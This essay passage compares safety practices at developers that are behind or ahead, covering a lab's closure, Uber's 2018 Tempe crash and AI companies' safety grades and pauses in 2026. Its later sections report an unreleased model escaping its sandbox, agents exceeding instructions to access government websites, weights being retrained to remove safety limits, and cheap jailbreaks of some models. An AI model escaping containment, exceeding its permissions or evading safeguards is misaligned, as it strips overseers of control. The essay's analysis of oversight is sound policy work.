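A developer that is closing down is no longer competing, and its situation would be the closest to Bhopal's. It leaves behind its models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and may be able to retrain it to ignore its safety limits.

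Model weights are much easier to dispose of than methyl isocyanate, since staff can delete a file in minutes. But the weights may be a failing developer's most valuable asset, and its creditors will want to sell them. Cloud companies or business partners may also hold copies. Until the weights are sold, someone has to keep paying for security, and the best security engineers may leave early, as skilled staff did at Bhopal. The buyer may not hire the people who know the model's faults.

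If the developer has already published the weights, there is nothing left to guard. If it has kept a powerful model private, it could agree in advance who will take custody of the weights, who must approve a sale and when to delete them. It would also have to set aside money for this while it still had some, as with a decommissioning fund for a chemical plant.

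## Uber's self-driving programme and the Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). ATG was far behind its main rival, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and was testing without several safeguards it could have had. It still had plenty of money, so the case shows how hurry can affect a developer that can afford to be careful.

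### Uber's position in early 2018

Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, started in 2015 with 40 employees and had more than 1,000 by the time of the crash, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Later in 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees, read internal emails, and reported that the unit was spending $600 million a year. Others put the figure closer to $1 billion. Uber as a whole lost nearly $1 billion in a single quarter that year. Morris (2018) explained in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that self-driving cars were supposed to fix these losses by sparing Uber the cost of drivers.

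Developers often measure progress by how far a car drives before its human operator has to take over. Uber's cars averaged 0.8 miles in one week of March 2017, according to internal documents described by Morris (2017). Engadget (2017) put Waymo's figure at 5,128 miles and attributed the gap largely to experience, since Waymo had driven more than 635,000 miles in 2016 alone. A year later Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles. For 2017, Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles between takeovers and General Motors more than 1,200. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* cites the New York Times for these later figures.

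The figures are not strictly comparable. Waymo and General Motors reported theirs to California's regulator, while Uber's were internal and Arizona required no such reports. Uber's 2017 figure counted every takeover, including those for misread lane markings. A cautious developer may also record more takeovers than a careless one. But even if only one in a hundred of Uber's takeovers would have counted in Waymo's reports, meeting the 13-mile target would have meant 1,300 miles between counted takeovers, less than a quarter of Waymo's distance.

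ATG's managers also had deadlines. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing the unit but decided to keep it. The managers planned to give him a demonstration ride in April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. Uber hoped to open a self-driving taxi service in Arizona by December. Its test cars had driven one million miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash. Some employees could earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, although Uber later said that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had ended the practice.

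### The missing safeguards

Most of what is known about ATG's safeguards comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's explanation for the missing safety plan comes from Techyes (2019).

| Safeguard | Position in March 2018 | Uber's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Second operator in each car | Removed in September and October 2017 | A new tablet let one person do both jobs, and Uber could run more cars |
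| The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever the car drove itself | Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritise between two systems |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed by one second, and not used if it could only soften a crash | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres |
| Safety division and formal safety plan | Did not exist | Its policies and engineering practices, taken together, could be considered a plan |

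Commercial pressure best explains Uber's decision to remove the second operator from its test cars. With one person in each car, the same staff could drive twice as many miles. A second person can spot a pedestrian or tell the driver to put down a phone, although an Uber spokesperson said the role was to record feedback, not to keep the car safe. Some employees warned managers that people working alone would find it harder to stay alert. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two operators per car, according to Fortune (2019).

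Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking because it was incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, and Volvo agreed that it was. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had made the two systems compatible by changing its radar's frequency and working out with Volvo which system should have priority. It could have done this before testing on public roads, and hurry may explain why it didn't.

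The reasons for the braking delay are mixed. In November 2017 an ATG product document limited the year-end demonstration to one "bad experience" per ride. Uber used that term for events such as harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Two days later, Business Insider reports, several engineers said they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They wrote that sudden braking or swerving could itself cause a crash. The concern was reasonable, because engineers said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects. The timing suggests that passenger comfort also played a part, but doesn't prove it. The engineers were relying on an alert human to brake, and ATG had just halved the number of people in the car.

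There is less sign that commercial pressure explains why ATG lacked a safety division. It had a technical team for system safety, but ATG's head of operations also served as safety manager and had no experience of safety management. No federal rule required a safety plan. The unit had grown more than 25-fold in three years and may have neglected to set up a safety division. There is no evidence that managers rejected one to save time or money.

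A camera in each car filmed the operator, but because of this neglect, supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. ATG dismissed nine and retrained the others, but still didn't check the recordings regularly.

Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed ATG's leaders complaining about poorly trained operators and frequent accidents. Miller proposed putting a second operator back in the cars, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Smart Cities Dive adds Miller's estimate that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles. At that rate, three million miles would have produced about 200 collisions. Uber's records list only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving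 mode from September 2016 until the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. Miller may have included minor scrapes and cars that people were driving manually, but the warning about lone operators did not depend on the estimate.

### The last seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road when its radar first detected Herzberg roughly 107 metres ahead, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

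| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
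| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ended; sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Every time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing. Yet ATG trained its operators to watch for this, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

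Removing the one-second delay would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s², its speed on impact would have been given by:

v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3 ≈ 60, so v ≈ 7.8 m/s, or about 17 mph

But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. The brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, longer than the time left after the software had wasted more than four seconds. With this limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

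The Volvo's own system would probably have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and the car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash with the same model of car and a dummy, the car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

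An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes. Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Vasquez told investigators that Uber's tablet was the distraction, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time.

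### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by the phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively, and doing too little to guard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three failings to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

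Visual Expert, the website of a specialist in human perception, calls this conclusion astonishing because the NTSB's report explains at length that people are bad at watching reliable machines. The criticism is fair with regard to prevention. Vasquez broke a clear rule, and most operators presumably did not watch television at work. But with 254 operators at the Tempe site, Uber should have expected some to lose concentration. It could have protected pedestrians by keeping a second person in the car or leaving the Volvo's automatic braking on.

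### Uber's changes and the sale of the unit

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber closed its Tempe site in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, and a camera sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

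Uber also left the Volvo's safety systems on, removed the braking delay and let its own software brake to soften the impact when a crash was unavoidable. The software now kept track of objects when it reclassified them and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation, this version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and expected to need four or five years to put a full safety management system in place.

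Some of the old pressure remained. At a meeting in September 2018, ATG's leaders heard that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents seen by Business Insider. In 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the sale partly to poor safety. The crash set the unit back, but ATG was already far behind and expensive, and Uber might have sold it even without the crash.

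### Comparison with Bhopal

Both companies halved the number of people watching a dangerous system, UCIL on its MIC shifts and Uber in its cars. UCIL wanted to reduce its losses, but Uber was spending heavily and wanted more test miles from its staff. Falling behind can therefore lead a company to cut protection even when it has a large budget. ATG's managers also feared that Khosrowshahi might close the unit, but they rushed to show progress, whereas at Bhopal skilled people left and repairs went undone.

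People first stopped using the Volvo's automatic braking and the refrigeration at Bhopal because of technical faults rather than cost. Each company could have fixed the fault but relied on operators instead, and then made it harder for them to respond in time. The Volvo's braking would probably have prevented Herzberg's death on its own, but refrigeration was less certain to prevent the disaster at Bhopal.

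UCIL was already winding down the Bhopal plant, so an accident there could do little further harm to that business, whatever it cost the parent company. ATG, by contrast, had hardly any business yet, and its value depended on being allowed to keep testing and on people being willing to ride in its cars. Uber had removed the second operator to help it catch up, but after the crash ATG lost nine months of testing on public roads and its Arizona site, while Waymo and General Motors kept testing.

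## How AI companies behind and ahead have treated safety

Developers of general AI models, the kind used in chatbots and coding assistants, offer a broader test than Uber. In 2025 and 2026, the companies with the best models also did the most safety work. But Meta and xAI, two American companies that were behind, moved in opposite directions on safety. The leaders also weakened some of their safety promises, citing their competitors.

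### Who was ahead in late 2026

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third in overall ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no model in the top three. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, is now part of SpaceX and appears as SpaceXAI in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Mistral and the three Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them.

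Revenue is harder to compare. Kraus (2025) reported in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue and that Anthropic was reportedly earning more than $333 million a month, or about $4 billion a year. Both figures are more than a year old. Google, Meta, Alibaba and SpaceX develop AI inside much larger businesses, so any ranking by AI revenue for late 2026 would be partly guesswork.

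AI shares fell sharply that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Such a fall matters most to companies that need new investors. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards stock market listings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI can draw on money from their owners' other businesses, although Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are spending more cash than they bring in because of data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in front, may therefore depend more on investors' confidence than several of those behind them.

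### The independent grades

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table also includes scores from the *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous.

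| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | Yes |
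| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

The three companies with the best models have the three best scores, and their average rose from 2.17 to 2.32 in a year. The average for the four other companies graded in both years rose only from 0.82 to 0.83, because xAI's fall offset the others' gains. The institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions, so small changes mean little, but xAI's score nearly halved.

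The gap is especially wide in testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test versions of their models that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, bring in outside testers and pay people who find flaws. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F for risk assessment because the reviewers found little of substance to assess. Even the leaders had not run controlled trials to test whether their flagship models make people better at causing harm, and almost no company had its tests independently reviewed.

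These grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and three of the four failed. They may do safety work that outsiders cannot see. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those views could make all the grades harsh, but they do not explain why Anthropic scored eight times as much as Mistral.

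The research organisation FAR.AI measured how much it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Google had one of the best safety frameworks in the industry, yet its model did about as badly as xAI's on this test.

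### Mistral's objection

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. A business that downloads Mistral's weights can retrain the model and add whatever safety controls it needs. Mistral also thinks it is risky to let "a handful of companies" decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

The objection is partly right. One of the 37 indicators covers whether a company prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and no developer can prevent this once it has published the weights. A company that sells access through its own servers can also watch for misuse and block users.

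But most of the indicators apply equally to open models. Mistral could publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Testing is even more important for an open model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI told the institute that it had retrained an open model on biological and cyber tasks before releasing it, to estimate the worst that others could do with it. Alibaba and Z.ai also publish weights, and they scored more than two and a half times as much as Mistral.

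Further evidence suggests that open models need more protection. In December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* on tests of how models behave when they carry out tasks by themselves. The models differed widely, and open-weight models did worst. Businesses can add their own controls, as Mistral points out, but someone who wants to misuse a model won't add them.

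### xAI and Meta

xAI has published a safety framework, but the reviewers called its limits "effectively non-binding" because nothing connects a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The framework names no one to make that decision and sets up no advisory or audit body. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no test results on whether xAI's models could speed up AI research. They also criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including children.

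xAI was also late with its documents. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework. It released Grok 4 that July and published the model's safety report in August, about six weeks later. Google had made the same mistake that spring, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its safety report.

Lack of resources is a poor explanation for xAI's record. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was the largest AI data centre in the world. A few more weeks of testing would have used very little of its capacity.

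Meta was also behind, but it rose from sixth to fourth place in the half-year before July 2026. It published a fuller framework and ran more internal and external tests. The reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. They still found serious faults, including that Meta had not disclosed its danger thresholds and had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company. Even so, Meta's improvement shows that a company can take more care while trying to catch up.

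### The Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. Z.ai answered the survey and reported a safety team of more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as blocking attempts to get round a model's limits. It also said it had held a full emergency drill in the past year and could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. The reviewers thought Alibaba's models did better than expected on safety tests, and credited the company with being open about the models' misbehaviour. They found little to assess at DeepSeek.

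Chinese law partly explains why these companies publish so little. Developers must register their algorithms with the state, pass a security assessment before launching a service and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company with these duties has less reason to publish voluntary promises, and foreign reviewers can't see most of what it tells regulators.

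However, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the most extreme risks from advanced models, so a company can meet all its legal duties without testing for them. One reviewer called leaving those risks entirely to the government "complete passivity". The grades for these companies may be somewhat too low, but the missing tests are probably a real weakness.

### How the leaders loosened their promises

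Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each promised in some form to stop development if their models came too close to set danger levels. By June 2026 they had all weakened or dropped that promise. Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves less carefully. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its promise, and Meta had also retreated.

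The companies reason that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, it loses its influence and the danger remains. But four of the nine graded companies have no published framework, so a leader looking for a less careful competitor will always find one. A laggard can therefore make the industry less safe without having an accident, because its conduct gives the leaders a reason to lower their standards. The race models predicted something similar, although in those models the leader reacts to a rival close behind.

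Leading companies also shortened or postponed tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, down from several months. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that outsiders had finished testing its latest model after many of its staff were already using it. It also had no written policy requiring it to tell the authorities if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model's summary document.

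### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, although its revised promises no longer clearly required it to. The pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing software. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

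Under OpenAI's new rules, monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must stop the training or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitoring increases the computing power used in development by about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass this cost directly to customers.

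A second pause followed within weeks. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

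During the second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before its annual developer conference. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI was worried that it might do things nobody had authorised.

These decisions were expensive, but they may not have been pure self-sacrifice. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing users were taking up so much capacity. Pausing training can free chips to serve customers, although there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for that reason.

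OpenAI had also promised in its framework to "halt further development" if a model reached Critical, the highest risk level, until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts thought OpenAI's models might already have reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework when it announced the August pause.

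Anthropic did not pause. It pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI stop. That may be correct, but Anthropic was judging its own safeguards and had an interest in finding them adequate. It did accept a commercial loss earlier in 2026, when it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models and lost a contract with the US Defense Department.

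The pauses did OpenAI little lasting harm. In November its GPT-6.2 Astra was still one of the two highest-ranked models, even though Google had released four models in seven weeks. A company with a strong product can probably lose a few weeks without serious harm. A company in fifth place may fear that it can't, but OpenAI was hurt so little that this fear looks exaggerated.

### Rank, money, culture or law

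The leading AI companies are also at the top of the safety table, but among the rest, a company's position in the race is a poor guide to its safety ranking. Part of the link may come from the models rather than their developers' attitudes. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that the US government told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities, and asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. A company with weaker models has less to test and receives fewer such demands.

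Funding explains very little of the difference in companies' safety scores. Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI all belong to large businesses with other sources of income, and their average score in July 2026 was 1.21, compared with 1.32 for the other five companies. Anthropic, which depends on investors, came first, while xAI, which has SpaceX behind it, received a failing grade. A sudden shortage of cash could still lead a company to cut safety work, as studies of companies that broke their loan terms suggest, but no developer in the index is known to have been in that position.

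Company culture explains the differences in safety records better. Anthropic describes itself as having started as a safety research lab, and its safety teams reflect that. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of advanced AI, according to the reviewers, and Mistral came last. Meta improved after a change of leadership. But this explanation can become circular, since people often judge a company's culture by its safety record. A leader's views also may not predict that record. Musk personally supported a strict Californian AI safety bill in 2024, and xAI still received an F.

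Home-country law does more to explain which documents companies publish than how careful they are. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian law and the EU's AI Act, and other companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But American companies' scores ranged from 0.65 to 2.66 under the same national government. Mistral had the lowest score of all, even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of the three regions.

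Mistral's case also shows how a company that is behind can influence the law. In 2022 France proposed extending the AI Act to cover general AI models. Mistral then started up and raised 105 million euros. By late 2023 France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models, so that European companies could compete. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. Kraus thinks the company helps explain France's reversal. Governments have good reason to want a national AI company, but they may then hesitate to regulate the only one they have, much as Madhya Pradesh hesitated to regulate a large employer.

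Culture and leadership therefore seem to explain the most, and law has a clear effect on what companies put in writing. With only nine companies, this is a judgement and not a statistical result.

### What nobody outside the companies can check

The hypothesis that developers that fall behind neglect safety is about spending, and developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. The institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai gave a number, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only named or described their teams. OpenAI's figure of 20% is unusual, and it covers only monitoring during development. The institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights from theft.

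Growth in a developer's safety team can be misleading if the developer doesn't publish its budget. Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $150 million a year while its total spending grows from $2 billion to $6 billion. It can truthfully announce a 50% increase even though safety's share of spending has halved, from 5% to 2.5%. If investors then lose confidence and the company quietly moves half its safety researchers to other projects, outsiders may not find out for months. This lack of disclosure also means that nobody can yet say whether the fall in AI shares has affected safety work.

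Regulators could ask for a few figures each year, such as the number of safety staff, their share of computing power and the time between a model's final tests and its release. Companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as safety, so the rules would need strict definitions. Even imperfect figures would show large cuts if each company had to count the same way every year.

### Rules for companies ahead and behind

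The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary agreements. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to give security agencies early access to their models but gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump.

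On 3 December the six companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post also published as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

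The accord's main strength is that it includes Meta and SpaceX as well as the leading developers. If the auditors look for the same things at each company, xAI will have to explain its missing tests. But *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties for missing a deadline. The companies will also choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client. UCC's 1982 audit of Bhopal found many of the right problems, but nobody outside the company could make it fix them.

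State laws are binding but narrower. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed. A small company with a dangerous model could therefore escape most of the law. The computing threshold may also miss models from large companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer calculations than this. Illinois has gone further in one respect by requiring independent audits.

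Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models: the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but was asking for mandatory national rules a year later, as Lehane (2026) explains on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

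In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Under his plan, the government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

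Sacks has a point about fixed costs. If audits and tests cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. Anthropic already employs the necessary staff, so it could meet the rules more easily than a new competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by paying for some of the testing or by exempting models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous.

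The objection is much weaker against the waiting period, which would slow the leaders first. If a competitor is six months behind and keeps working while the leader waits, a delay of 60 to 90 days would close a third to half of the gap. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose such a delay. The wait could still cause trouble if it left two companies nearly level, unless both then had to obey the same limits.

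Many developers have not signed the accord, including Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Amazon, which released a model with downloadable weights on 1 December. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to have a safety framework, and it can apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. Mistral will be an early test of whether European officials enforce that rule against a company their governments want to succeed. An American law could stop American businesses from using a dangerous foreign model, but it could not remove copies that people elsewhere have already downloaded. The only effective check on an open model is one made in the developer's own country before release.
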